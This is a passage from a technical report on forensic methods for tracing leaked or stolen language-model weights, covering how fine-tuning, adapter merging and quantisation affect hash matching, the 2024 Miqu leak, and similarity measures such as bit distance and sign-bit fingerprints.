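| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Reinforcement | 68.3% |
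| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | Reinforcement | 91.7% |

Fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% of the stored values unchanged in the three supervised models, and 36% to 92% unchanged in the 12 models trained by reinforcement learning. The two UniReason models are the best comparison, since they started from the same weights and ended up about equally good at mathematics.

An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), found higher shares of unchanged values after reinforcement learning, from 68.5% to 96.0%. It treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance makes no difference for a weight of 0.01, because the smallest possible change in bf16 is six times as large. But bf16 numbers below about 0.002 are less than 0.00001 apart, so a small weight could change and still count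 as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. The stored value moves 128 places along the sequence of bf16 numbers, but the earlier test would miss the change. Small weights are also the most likely to change when updates are small.

Mukherjee and colleagues also published results for stricter limits. With a limit of 0.00000001, which is nearly the same as requiring identical bits, the share of values counted as unchanged in the model Eurus-7b-kto falls from 96.0% to 71.8%. Across the 12 models compared at that limit, the share ranges from 50.4% to 87.6%.

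The choice of models explains some of the remaining difference between the studies. The lowest figures in Zhu and colleagues' study come from a model trained for more than 3,000 steps. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of unchanged values falls as reinforcement learning goes on. Mukherjee and colleagues saw this share level off at around 80% in one model, though they used the looser test.

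The type of training is only a rough guide to how many values change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on answers the model itself had written left 69% to 91% of values unchanged, as measured by their test. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, which they class as reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. They concluded that a model changes less when its training data resembles what it would already write.

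Training without a master copy can also leave values unchanged. Singh examined six weight matrices in each of 40 public versions of SmolVLA, a small robot-control model. The versions' settings suggested that they were trained this way. Although their learning rate was 0.0001, more than 30 times the rate in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, a median of 22% of the values still had the same bits as the original. In a model trained from scratch, only 0.1% matched, so coincidence can't explain the result. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that people who train this way may use higher learning rates to make up for the lost updates. Higher rates would change more values.

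### Why blocks rarely survive

Exact matching needs long stretches of unchanged values. A 512-byte block holds 256 bf16 weights, and changing any one of them changes the block's hash. Suppose that 91.7% of the values are unchanged, as in UloRL-A3B, and that the changes are scattered independently. The chance that a block survives is:

0.917^256 ≈ 2.3 × 10^−10

The chance that a given block survives unchanged is about 2 in 10 billion. A model with 30 billion weights has about 117 million blocks of 256 weights, so the expected number of surviving blocks is about 0.03. An examiner would usually find no matching block, even though the model still had more than nine tenths of its original values.

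The result depends heavily on the share of unchanged values:

| Values unchanged | 512-byte blocks expected to survive, of 117 million | 4,096-byte blocks expected to survive, of 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 91.7% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 95% | 230 | 0 |
| 99% | 8.9 million | 0.02 |
| 99.9% | 91 million | 1.9 million |

If fine-tuning left 95% of the weights unchanged, a search for matching 512-byte blocks would probably succeed, but none of the finished models in these studies reached that level under a strict test. Chunks average 64 KiB, or 32,768 weights, so they would be even less likely to match than 4,096-byte blocks. A large matrix has millions of weights, so its tensor hash would almost certainly change.

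Wang and colleagues compared three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original and found that most of the differences between weights were zero or close to zero. This makes the files easier to compress, but a hash matches only if every weight it covers is unchanged.

A stolen checkpoint is easier to detect if it is only a few training steps away from one in the reference set. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, more than 98% of bf16 values were the same in checkpoints up to eight steps apart. At 98%, about 0.57% of 512-byte blocks would be unchanged, or about 155,000 in a model with 7 billion weights. A developer who listed the blocks of a checkpoint every 16 steps would always have one within eight steps of the stolen copy. For a 400-step run, the list would cover 25 checkpoints and take up about 17 gigabytes, at 25 bytes per block. The 512-byte blocks are worth the extra space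 here because probably no 4,096-byte blocks would be unchanged. The blocks would also have to line up with the disk's sectors, as in any search for fixed blocks.

### When changes fall in bands

Zhu and colleagues found that weights in some positions are more likely to change than others, whereas the calculation assumes that all are equally likely to change. They took five models that different groups had made from the same 1.5-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning, and mapped the changed values in one layer. The changes formed stripes. In the query, key and value matrices, some rows changed much more than others. In the attention output matrix, which combines the results from a layer's heads, the stripes ran down the columns.

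More blocks stay intact when changes are spread unevenly across a model's rows. Suppose again that 91.7% of a 30-billion-weight model's values are unchanged, but that the share is 99% in half of the rows and 84.4% in the rest. The expected number of surviving 512-byte blocks rises from 0.03 to about 4.5 million, nearly all of them in the rows with fewer changes. If the shares are instead 95% and 88.4%, the expected number is about 116. These splits are illustrative, since Zhu and colleagues did not report how the unchanged values were distributed among the rows of UloRL-A3B.

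Row stripes suit block matching because a weight file normally stores each row as one continuous run. A row of 4,096 bf16 weights fills 8,192 bytes, or 16 blocks of 512 bytes. Column stripes cross every row, so a block stays unchanged only if it fits between two stripes. However, a gap of at least 256 unchanged columns could leave matching blocks in thousands of rows if it lines up with the block boundaries.

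Fine-tuning probably leaves few rows unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and measured the rank (the number of independent rows) of the resulting matrices. The average rank was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum, depending on the model. An unchanged row contains only zeros after the subtraction, so it can't add to the rank. If these averages hold for a square matrix with 4,096 rows, at most about 33 of its rows can be unchanged. Even a few unchanged rows in each matrix would be enough for an examiner with a list of row hashes.

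The positions of the stripes are also partly predictable. In the query matrix that Zhu and colleagues mapped, 58% of the positions that changed in either of two models changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. A developer could fine-tune its own model several times, see which blocks tend to stay unchanged, and prioritize those in the reference set, though nobody appears to have tried this.

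No one seems to have published a count of the blocks that survive fine-tuning, either. Su, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility*, compared 512-byte pieces of 900 public models and found that only 7.98% resembled any other piece. But most of those models used 32-bit numbers, and the sample was not designed to pair models with their derivatives.

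The missing measurement would be simple to make with public models. Researchers could take an original and its fine-tuned version, line up the tensors, hash both in 512-byte blocks, 4,096-byte blocks and rows, and count the distinctive matches. They could then shuffle the positions of the changes and count again to see how much the stripes increase the number of matches. The test should cover many pairs and both types of training, because a result from one lightly trained model would be weak evidence about the rest.

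### Tensors that survive whole

A tensor can keep all its stored values through fine-tuning if the training software never updates it. People often freeze part of a model in this way to save memory or to protect what the model has already learned. For example, SmolVLA's training software by default updates only 99.9 million of the model's roughly 450 million weights, most of them in the part that controls the robot's movements. More than three quarters of the weights stay frozen.

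In October 2026, Singh found 8,196 public models on Hugging Face labelled as fine-tuned versions of SmolVLA. If their makers used the default settings and kept the same number format, a search for the frozen tensors' hashes should find nearly all of these models. Lan and colleagues also describe fine-tuned language models that share identical layers.

When nothing is frozen, the word table is a promising place to look for unchanged values. Each row belongs to one token, which is a word or part of a word. If a token never appears in the training data, its row gets no gradient when the model reads the data. Singh notes that most rows of the word table in π0.5, another robot-control model, received no gradient. Training data for a chatbot would use many more tokens but might still leave out rare ones, such as those for other languages.

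Fine-tuning changes the rows for common words, so the hash of the whole table would change. The examiner should hash each row separately. Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 rows in its word table, and their hashes would total only about 4 megabytes. Some models, especially small ones, use the same table for input and to predict the next token. In those models every row gets a gradient, because training adjusts the probability of every possible next token.

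Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, can change even the rows that get no gradient. If training keeps a master copy and uses a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink a weight by about 0.1%, which is too little to change its stored value. Raising the weight decay to 0.1 shrinks it by about 1%, which changes every stored value except zeros.

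Fine-tuning may leave normalisation tensors unchanged more often than weight matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the matrices in every layer had similar shares of unchanged values, but that normalisation tensors received "little to no updates". They used their looser test, which can miss changes in small weights. That probably doesn't matter here, because normalisation values are usually much larger than 0.002, and the test detects any change to a bf16 value that large.

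These tensors change so little because bf16 numbers are coarsely spaced. A value of 1 has to fall by about 0.002 before it rounds to a different number. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 in their own experiments, so a fall that large would take about 3,900 typical updates in the same direction.

The normalisation tensors in Llama 3.1 8B hold only about 0.003% of its weights, but a match on one distinctive tensor could identify the original model. The developer would first have to exclude from the reference set any tensors that contain only ones or also occur in open models. Tensors that receive "little to no updates" may also still have a few changed values, and a single changed value changes a tensor's hash.

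Of the groups behind these studies, only Hu and colleagues counted the tensors in which training left every stored value unchanged. In their 30-billion-weight model, about 5% to 6% of the tensors stayed the same from one step to the next. They don't say which ones, but normalisation tensors are likely candidates. The model also contains "experts", groups of weights that handle only some of the words. Even though their role is limited, 98% of the expert tensors changed at every step over ten steps, and only 14 (0.46%) never changed. After a full training run, there would probably be even fewer large tensors left to match.

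Mukherjee and colleagues and *Sparsity Curse* also give layer-by-layer figures, but they report the share of values that stayed the same in each layer, not the number of tensors with no changes at all. Even if 99% of a layer's values are unchanged, every matrix in it can have a new hash.

### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. For each matrix W that the user chooses, the software freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B. The model then behaves as if W had been replaced by:

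W + BA

Most programs also multiply BA by a fixed number. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A have 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even when B has a single column and A a single row.

If the user stores the adapter as a separate file, the original model's files don't change, so every file, tensor and block hash still matches. If only the adapter is on the drive, none of its tensors will match, because they are all new. The adapter's settings file usually names the original model, which is a useful lead, although anyone can edit the file. The original weights may be on another drive or server.

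The user can instead merge the adapter by calculating W + BA for each chosen matrix and saving the result as an ordinary model, which leaves no separate adapter to find. Nearly every entry of BA is nonzero, so any value in a chosen matrix can change. Rounding will cancel some of the smaller changes, but the hash of the whole matrix will almost certainly be different. The developer can't list the new hash in advance without the adapter.

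Merging doesn't affect the other tensors, though. Llama 3.1 8B has 291 tensors, including seven matrices in each of its 32 layers. The number that keep their hashes depends on which matrices the adapter covers:

| Matrices covered by the adapter | Tensors unchanged | Share of weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Query and value matrices in every layer | 227 | 92% |
| All seven matrices in every layer | 67 | 13% |

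Even when the adapter covers every matrix in every layer, all the normalisation tensors still match, and so do the word table and the output matrix unless the user has added new words. The word table and the output matrix each have more than 500 million weights, so a match with either would be strong evidence, provided no open model shares it.

These counts follow from the model's design and assume that the merged model is saved in bf16. None of the studies above measured how often tensors survive merging in practice. Some people train the word table along with the adapter, which changes it too. A thief who expects a search for tensor hashes can also change one value in each unchanged tensor, with almost no effect on the model. That would defeat the tensor hashes but leave nearly all the rows, chunks and blocks in those tensors intact.

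## Quantisation and hashes computed in advance

Quantisation rewrites nearly all of a model's weights, so hashes of the original tensors, rows, chunks and blocks no longer match, even without further training. The simpler quantisation methods use a fixed calculation, so the developer can run it on the original weights in advance and add hashes of the results to the reference set.

### One block in Q8_0

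Q8_0 is one of the simplest GGUF number types. It divides each tensor into blocks of 32 weights and stores a 16-bit scale and 32 eight-bit integers for each block, according to *rlx-gguf 0.2.6*, the documentation of a program that reads and writes GGUF files. The scale is the largest absolute value in the block divided by 127. The software divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number.

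Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.0625, which makes the scale about 0.000492. Four of the block's weights change as follows, with the stored bits in hexadecimal:

| Original weight | Bits in bf16 | Weight divided by scale | Stored integer | Bits in Q8_0 | Weight after restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.062500 | 3D80 | 127.00 | 127 | 7F | 0.062496 |
| −0.030029 | BCF6 | −61.02 | −61 | C3 | −0.030018 |
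| 0.010010 | 3C24 | 20.34 | 20 | 14 | 0.009842 |
| 0.001999 | 3B03 | 4.06 | 4 | 04 | 0.001968 |

The block shrinks from 64 bytes to 34, and none of these weights keeps its original bits. To run the model, the software multiplies each integer by the scale, which gives a value close but not equal to the original. In this block, eight neighbouring bf16 values all round to 20, so nobody can tell which one was the original.

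Quantised GGUF files usually keep the small normalisation tensors as 32-bit numbers. The loading log of one quantised file, posted in a Hugging Face discussion, lists 532 tensors as 32-bit numbers and 264 as 8-bit integers. If the converter changed only the number type of the normalisation tensors from bf16, an examiner can convert them back to bf16 and match them with the original. The normalisation tensors hold very few of the weights, and the usual cautions about tensors full of ones apply.

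### Quantising the original in advance

For the examiner to find the large matrices, the developer has to quantise the original model in every common format and hash each resulting tensor. The examiner then searches for these hashes in the same way as any others.

The list should cover number types rather than named versions of a model, because a label such as "Q4_K_M" stands for a recipe that gives different tensors different types. Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a guide to running its models, explains that users can also choose their own mix, such as one type for the word table and another for everything else. The same recipe can also produce different mixes. One described in a llama.cpp change note stores an eighth of the matrices of a certain kind in a 5-bit type, but only if the user hasn't supplied an extra file called an importance matrix. If the developer hashes every tensor in every type, the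 list covers all these mixes.

A test script in llama.cpp names 21 quantised types. Llama 3.1 8B has 226 matrices and 65 normalisation tensors, so a full list would have at most:

226 × 21 + 65 = 4,811 hashes

At 32 bytes each, they would take up about 154 kilobytes. A thousand checkpoints would need 154 megabytes.

The developer can also hash each quantised row. A GGUF block never extends past the end of a row, so the software quantises every row separately. Row hashes would still match if someone had reordered a matrix's rows or added words to the word table before quantising. For a model with 8.5 million rows, the row hashes for all 21 types would take up about 5.7 gigabytes.

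Quantising takes longer than hashing. According to its documentation, *hf2q 0.1.2*, a conversion program for Apple computers, takes 8 to 15 minutes to convert a model with 26 billion weights to a 5-bit format. If every quantisation type took that long, one checkpoint would need three to five hours. A developer with 1,000 checkpoints might do this only for the ones a thief would most want. The developer has to quantise a checkpoint before deleting it, because nobody can calculate the quantised version's hash from the original's. If a new format becomes popular after the checkpoint is deleted, the developer can't add a hash for that format.

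### Does the same calculation give the same bytes?

For the simplest types, different quantisers probably produce identical output from the same weights. llama.cpp has one quantiser written in C and another in Python, and its test script compares their output bit by bit on 8,388,608 random numbers. hf2q's developer rewrote the quantiser in a third language and describes its output as byte-identical to llama.cpp's for the standard types, but later withdrew that release.

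localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* tested 53 quantised files from four uploaders and measured how far each one's predictions differed from the original model's. It found that Q8_0 was "identical across all four uploaders". This suggests that the Q8_0 tensors were identical too, but localbench did not compare the files' hashes.

Small differences in arithmetic can still change a tensor. In a block whose largest weight is 0.06982421875, a weight exactly half that size should come to 63.5 when divided by the scale. A program that calculates the scale in 32-bit numbers and multiplies by its reciprocal gets 63.499996 and stores 63. A program that divides 127 by the largest weight and multiplies by the result gets 63.5 and stores 64.

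Such cases are common because bf16 values are coarsely spaced. If the weights follow a bell curve, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has tens of thousands of weights that are exactly half as large as the largest in their block. The two programs give different results for only some of these, but a single difference changes the tensor's hash. The developer should therefore run the programs that people use instead of writing its own version from the formula.

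More elaborate quantisation types are probably more sensitive to small numerical differences. Q4_K, for example, divides weights into blocks of 256, each split into smaller groups, and the software searches for the scales that give the smallest error. When two candidates are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can change which one the software chooses.

Hardware might cause such differences. In *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*, a change to llama.cpp, bmwiedemann (2025) noted that compiling the program on different machines produced different program files, which made results hard to verify. This usually happens because the compiler adapts the program to the machine's processor. Two such programs may still produce the same tensors, but the tensors could differ if one program uses a processor's ability to multiply and add in a single step, which rounds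 once instead of twice.

Whole-file hashes are even less reliable, because they also cover descriptive fields that tensor hashes leave out. When llama.cpp added direct conversion to Q8_0 in May 2024, the programmer had to add a missing descriptive field that "was messing with the checksums", according to the change note in *gguf-py*.

No one seems to have published a count of how many tensors match across llama.cpp releases and processors. It would be easy to make one by quantising a public model with a few releases from each year, on Intel, AMD and Apple processors, and counting the different hashes for each tensor. Even if every tensor had five versions, the developer could list them all, and the hashes for Llama 3.1 8B would take up less than a megabyte.

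### Methods that use sample text

Many quantisation methods also run the model on a sample of text, known as calibration data, to find which weights matter most. GPTQ rounds a matrix in stages and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the error so far. Before rounding, AWQ enlarges the weights that handle the strongest signals so that they lose less precision. In llama.cpp, a user can make an importance matrix, which records how strong the signals are for each column of a weight matrix.

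An importance matrix affects the choice of scale. Bartowski, who publishes many quantised models, has explained that the software tries a range of scales for each group of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error on the important weights. Suppose a group has two weights. Scale A gives them errors of 0.1 and 0.3, and scale B gives errors of 0.2 and 0.2. If both weights are equally important, the software picks B, because its squared errors add up to 0.08 and A's to 0.10. If the first weight counts four times as much, the totals are 0.13 for A and 0.20 for B, so the software picks A. The same original weights can therefore produce different stored bytes.

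The developer can't list every possible result, because a user can choose any text and other settings also affect the result. For example, the 4-bit quantiser in the Nvidia forum post *Introducing Spark Auto Round /w OpenCode Instruct dataset* defaults to 512 samples of 2,048 tokens and 1,000 rounds of adjustment, and users can change all three numbers as well as the text. Versions of public models multiply quickly. In April 2026, *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) tested 87 quantised files of a single model from seven uploaders.

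This problem does not affect Q8_0 because llama.cpp ignores the importance matrix for that type. This probably explains why localbench found no difference between the four uploaders' Q8_0 files.

Many users don't choose their own calibration text, so a developer could run its own model on the popular texts in advance and hash the results. For example, *gemma-2-9b-it-iMat-GGUF* by qwp4w3hyb names a calibration file by bartowski and the exact version of llama.cpp used, and hf2q has a built-in calibration text by bartowski.

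Those hashes may not match even if a thief used the same text, because calibration involves running the model, and the results can depend on the computer. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, by Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, reports that fixed image-processing networks with fixed inputs gave inconsistent results across 75 platforms. The software also changes. A llama.cpp change note records that the importance-matrix tool switched to the single-step multiply and add. Even with a published matrix, a user may be unable to recreate a file. On the Hugging Face page for bartowski's quantised Qwen3.8 27B, someone reported that the matrix had no entries for one layer, so attempts to rebuild the smallest versions failed.

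Most of these differences are tiny and would change the chosen scale in very few blocks. But a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 65,536 blocks of 256. If each block had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, the whole matrix would have about a 0.1% chance of staying the same. A row has only 16 blocks, so about 99.8% of the rows would still match. Row hashes are therefore a better choice than whole-matrix hashes for the popular calibration texts.

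### When fine-tuning comes first

Quantisation hides some of the changes that fine-tuning makes. In the Q8_0 example, suppose training moves the weight 0.010010 to the next bf16 value, 0.010071. Dividing it by the scale now gives 20.46 instead of 20.34, and the software still stores 20.

Any change to the block's largest weight changes the stored scale, because the 16-bit format that holds the scale has finer steps than bf16. If 0.0625 moves up to the next bf16 value, 0.062988, the scale rises from 0.000492 to 0.000496. The integers for the other three weights in the table stay the same, but the scale's stored bits change from 1008 to 1010.

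A tensor's hash matches only if every quantised block in it is identical. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 524,288 Q8_0 blocks. Even if 91.7% of the original values are unchanged, as in the most lightly altered model that Zhu and colleagues measured, about 43,500 blocks will have a different largest weight. Whole rows will almost never match either, because each has 128 blocks.

Single blocks have a much better chance. Assume that each changed weight moves by one bf16 step and that the weights follow a bell curve. About a quarter of the changes are then large enough to alter a stored integer. The chance that a block keeps both its scale and its integers is about:

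0.917 × (1 − 0.083 × 0.23)^31 ≈ 0.50

So about half of the 34-byte blocks would be unchanged, and the 32 integers in a block vary far too much to match by accident in separately trained models. An examiner who knows from the header where a tensor starts could hash its blocks one by one. For Llama 3.1 8B, a list of all 251 million blocks in Q8_0 would take about 6.3 gigabytes at 25 bytes each, but a list of one block in a hundred would need only 63 megabytes and still produce more than a million matches. The method is untested, and it would work much less well after supervised fine-tuning, which often changes most values by more than one step.

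Tensors that fine-tuning does not change are easier to find. Suppose someone merges an adapter that covers only the query and value matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, then quantises the model without using calibration data. The other matrices will be the same as in a quantised copy of the original, so they will match the hashes that the developer computed in advance.

### Shared tensors in the Gemma 2 repository

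One hash can often identify several quantised versions of a model. Hugging Face's *From Chunks to Blocks* (February 2025) described a test on bartowski's repository of 29 quantised versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Hugging Face's software reduced the repository from 191 gigabytes to 97 by removing duplicate chunks. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with their own software and got 93 gigabytes, whether they removed duplicate chunks or duplicate tensors. They suspected that Hugging Face's figure was slightly higher because its system used larger chunks.

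Hugging Face gave two reasons for the overlap: quantised weights can take fewer values, which leads to more repetition, and the versions have a lot in common. The second reason must account for nearly all of the overlap, because at 4.5 bits per weight, a 64 KiB chunk holds more than 100,000 weights, far too many to repeat by chance. If short repeated patterns were important, deduplicating chunks would also have saved more space than deduplicating tensors.

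The versions overlap because their recipes often store a given tensor in the same type. According to qwp4w3hyb, bartowski's versions with names ending in "_L" store the word table and output matrix in 16 bits. Protect AI's *bartowski / gemma-2-9b-it-GGUF*, a partial list of the repository's files, includes one called Q5_K_L. The word table holds about a tenth of the model's weights, so the rest can be identical to those in the ordinary 5-bit version. An examiner with the hash of a shared matrix would find both files.

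The test doesn't show how often files made by different people match, because all the files came from one uploader, who probably used the same importance matrix and llama.cpp release for most of them. A useful follow-up would compare tensor hashes across several uploaders' repositories, one number type at a time.

### The Miqu leak

The Mistral model files leaked in January 2024 were already quantised. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reported that a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the model to Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b on about 28 January, and that someone posted a link on the message board 4chan the same day. The prompt format on the upload page (the layout for questions to the model) was the same as Mistral's. The machine learning researcher Maxime Labonne asked whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". The Decoder's *Unintentional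 AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the model mostly matched or beat Mistral's best open model in users' tests.

None of this proved where the weights came from, since anyone can copy a prompt format and another company could have trained an equally good model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed their origin on 31 January, when he wrote on X that an employee of an early customer had "leaked a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had made that model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. On the upload page, Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral ("Might consider attribution") but did not ask for the files to be removed.

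Mensch did not mention hashes, but Mistral could have used them. If it had kept a copy of the files it gave the customer, a whole-file hash would have identified an unaltered upload within minutes. If the uploader had edited only the header, tensor hashes would still have matched.

Because of the watermark, hashes computed in advance from the original weights might not have matched the leaked copy. Mensch did not explain how the watermark worked. If it changed some of the weights, Mistral would have needed hashes of the marked version. If each customer's copy had a different mark, Mistral could also have used the hashes to identify which customer's copy had leaked.

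A user on the upload page suggested that the smaller files in the leak might come from quantising the larger one again. Rounding twice can give a different result from rounding once. For example, 2.46 rounds to 2, but if it is first rounded to 2.5, it then rounds up to 3. A developer can allow for this by converting each quantised version to every other type and hashing the results. A model built like the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 has 562 matrices, and 21 types make 420 such conversions, so the list would grow by 236,040 hashes, or about 7.6 megabytes.

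Others soon converted Miqu back to 16-bit numbers, which made it easier to fine-tune but could not restore the lost precision. The developer can list hashes of these versions too, because the conversion only multiplies the stored integers by their scales. Such hashes might also have identified some merged models. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a larger model that someone built by repeating layers of a 16-bit copy of Miqu and then quantised. If the merging software copied the layers unchanged, every matrix in the merged model would have had the same hash as one in the 16-bit copy before the model was quantised.

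## Matching by similarity of weights

Supervised fine-tuning can change nearly every stored value in a model, and if the thief then quantises the result, hashes computed in advance won't match either. But most of the changes are small, so the new weights stay close to the old ones. An examiner who measures how close they are may be able to link a derivative to its original even when no file, tensor, row or block matches. The results are less certain than hash matches, because someone has to decide how similar two models must be to count as related, and any cut-off can miss derivatives or link unrelated models.

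### General-purpose similarity digests

Examiners already have tools for finding files that are similar but not identical. Well-known examples are ssdeep, sdhash and TLSH. *ssdeeper* (Jakobs, Lambertz and Hilgert, 2022) divides such a tool into two functions. One turns each file into a digest, so that similar files get similar digests, and the other scores how alike two digests are. NIST had already produced reference sets for ssdeep and sdhash when *An evaluation of forensic similarity hashes* (Roussev, 2011) compared the two tools.

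ssdeep cuts a file into up to 64 pieces, at places that depend on the data, and reduces each piece to one character. It then compares the two strings of characters. A 4.3-gigabyte shard would have pieces averaging at least 67 megabytes, or more than 33 million bf16 weights. Even if fine-tuning left 99.9% of the weights unchanged, about 34,000 would change in a typical piece, so nearly every character would change too.

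sdhash uses much smaller features. It picks out distinctive 64-byte strings, hashes them into Bloom filters and compares the filters. In bf16, 64 bytes hold 32 weights. If 91.7% of the values are unchanged, as in the least altered model that Zhu and colleagues measured, and the changes are scattered evenly, about 6% of the features survive (0.917^32). If 68.3% are unchanged, only about 5 in a million do.

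Both tools rely on exact strings of bytes, so changing the lowest bit of one number in a string produces a different feature. They work well for edits that leave long stretches of the file intact, such as adding a paragraph to a document, but fine-tuning makes tiny changes almost everywhere in the file.

TLSH has the opposite problem. It counts how often short combinations of bytes occur in the file, and its digest records which are common and which are rare. Scattered small changes barely affect these counts. But the weights of most language models follow similar bell curves, so two unrelated bf16 models may have nearly the same counts. A TLSH match would then show only that both files hold bf16 weights, which is already clear from the header.

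Raff and Nicholas (2017), in *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash*, found that their method matched files corrupted with random noise much better than ssdeep or sdhash. This advantage may not extend to fine-tuned weights. The method builds a set of byte strings from each file, adding each string that is not already in the set, and then compares the sets. In data as irregular as trained weights, these strings would be only a few bytes long, and unrelated models would probably share many of them.

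No one seems to have published a test of these tools on the weights of language models. Research has concentrated on documents and programs. For example, in *Bytewise approximate matching*, Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues (2025) tested ssdeep, sdhash, TLSH and a fourth tool on executable files. *TLSH*, the paper that introduced the tool of that name, reports limitations of ssdeep and sdhash. Magonia's *Fuzzy Hashing Research*, a practitioner's summary of one evaluation, describes a bug in sdhash that greatly inflated the scores of more than half the files tested.

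A test on weights would be easy to run with public models and their known derivatives. It should include unrelated models with the same architecture, since these are the most likely source of false matches.

### Bit distance

A method designed for weights can compare each number with its counterpart in the other model. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure called bit distance for their work on storing models. For two models with n weights each, it is:

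D(w, ŵ) = (1/n) × Σ H(wᵢ, ŵᵢ)

Here wᵢ and ŵᵢ are the weights at position i in the two models, and H is the number of bits in which their stored forms differ. The sum covers all n positions, so D is the mean number of differing bits per weight. These are three pairs of bf16 values:

| First model | Second model | First model's bits (sign, exponent, mantissa) | Second model's bits | Bits that differ |
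|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010010 | 0.010071 | 0 01111000 0100100 | 0 01111000 0100101 | 1 |
| 0.010193 | 0.010254 | 0 01111000 0100111 | 0 01111000 0101000 | 4 |
| 0.010010 | −0.030029 | 0 01111000 0100100 | 1 01111001 1110110 | 5 |

The first two pairs are neighbouring bf16 numbers, but one pair differs in a single bit and the other in four, because adding 1 to a binary number sometimes carries across several digits. On average, moving to the next bf16 value flips about two bits.

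Wang and colleagues found that between models from the same family, most of the differences were in the lowest mantissa bits, and the sign bit almost never differed. Between models from different families, the differences were spread almost evenly over all 16 bit positions, except for one or two exponent bits that differed less often.

The researchers calculated the distance between every pair of 311 models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, about 48,000 pairs. When they linked the pairs whose distance was below a fixed threshold, each family formed a dense group with few links to the others. With a threshold of 4 bits, the method was 93.5% accurate at telling whether two models belonged to the same family.

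That still leaves about 1 decision in 15 wrong, and an accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many of the errors were false matches. The threshold is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' simulation, which put the expected distance between relatives at 3.5 to 6 bits. By that estimate, a threshold of 4 should miss many relatives. The simulation probably overstates the usual distance, because it allowed for changes with a standard deviation of up to 0.02, which is as large as a typical weight in many models. An unchanged copy has a distance of 0, which is below the simulated range.

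Lightly altered models should be far below the threshold. If 8.3% of a model's values each change by one bf16 step, the distance is only about 0.17. The difficult cases are models with extensive further training, and separate versions from the same developer. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, for instance, are about 4 bits apart.

Bit distance requires both complete sets of weights, with the same tensor shapes and the values in the same order. Before comparing them, an examiner would have to reverse any reordering of rows and convert a quantised model back to 16-bit numbers. The bigger obstacle is that someone has to bring the original weights and the suspect's files together, because a list of hashes isn't enough.

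### An illustration: 256 sign bits

Because sign bits are so stable, a small sample of them could serve as a fingerprint of a model's weights. The design below is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have tested it on language models.

The developer picks 256 random positions in the model's large matrices and records whether each weight is positive or negative. These signs take up 32 bytes, the same as a SHA-256 hash. The examiner reads the signs at the same positions in a suspect model and counts how many differ. The sample should leave out normalisation tensors, because their values are usually positive in every model.

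For an unrelated model, each sign has about a 50% chance of differing, so the expected number of differences is 128, with a standard deviation of 8. The chance of 64 or fewer is about 1 in 4 × 10^15.

In a derivative, a sign flips only if training pushes the weight past zero. If the weights and the changes both follow bell curves around zero, with standard deviations s and d, the share of signs that flip is:

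arctan(d/s) / π

| Size of the changes relative to the weights (d/s) | Signs expected to differ, of 256 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 50% | 38 |
| 100% | 64 |
| Unrelated model | 128 |

Most quantisation also preserves the signs of weights. All four weights in the earlier Q8_0 example kept their signs. A 4-bit format rounds many small weights to zero, which erases their signs, but the developer could avoid this by sampling only larger weights.

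The calculation for unrelated models assumes that their signs are independent. Shared structure could make false matches more common, so a developer would need to test the fingerprint on many open models before choosing a cut-off. The fingerprint would also fail if someone reordered the rows of the matrices and the examiner didn't reverse the change.

### Perceptual hashes of models

A perceptual hash of a photograph stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Liu, Chen and colleagues applied this idea to models in *Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection*. They trained a neural network to produce hashes of other networks. One part processes the weights, another processes a diagram of how the layers connect, and a final step merges the results into what they describe as a 100-bit hash.

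At a distance threshold of 0.1, the method detected every fine-tuned copy in the tests and every pruned copy (one made smaller by removing weights, or whole rows and layers). It wrongly linked 2.69% of unrelated pairs, compared with 9.5% for an earlier method. It was less reliable against random noise, detecting only 60% of the copies when the researchers added their strongest noise to half of the weights. Raising the threshold to 0.5 increased detection to 93%, but false matches rose to 10.45%.

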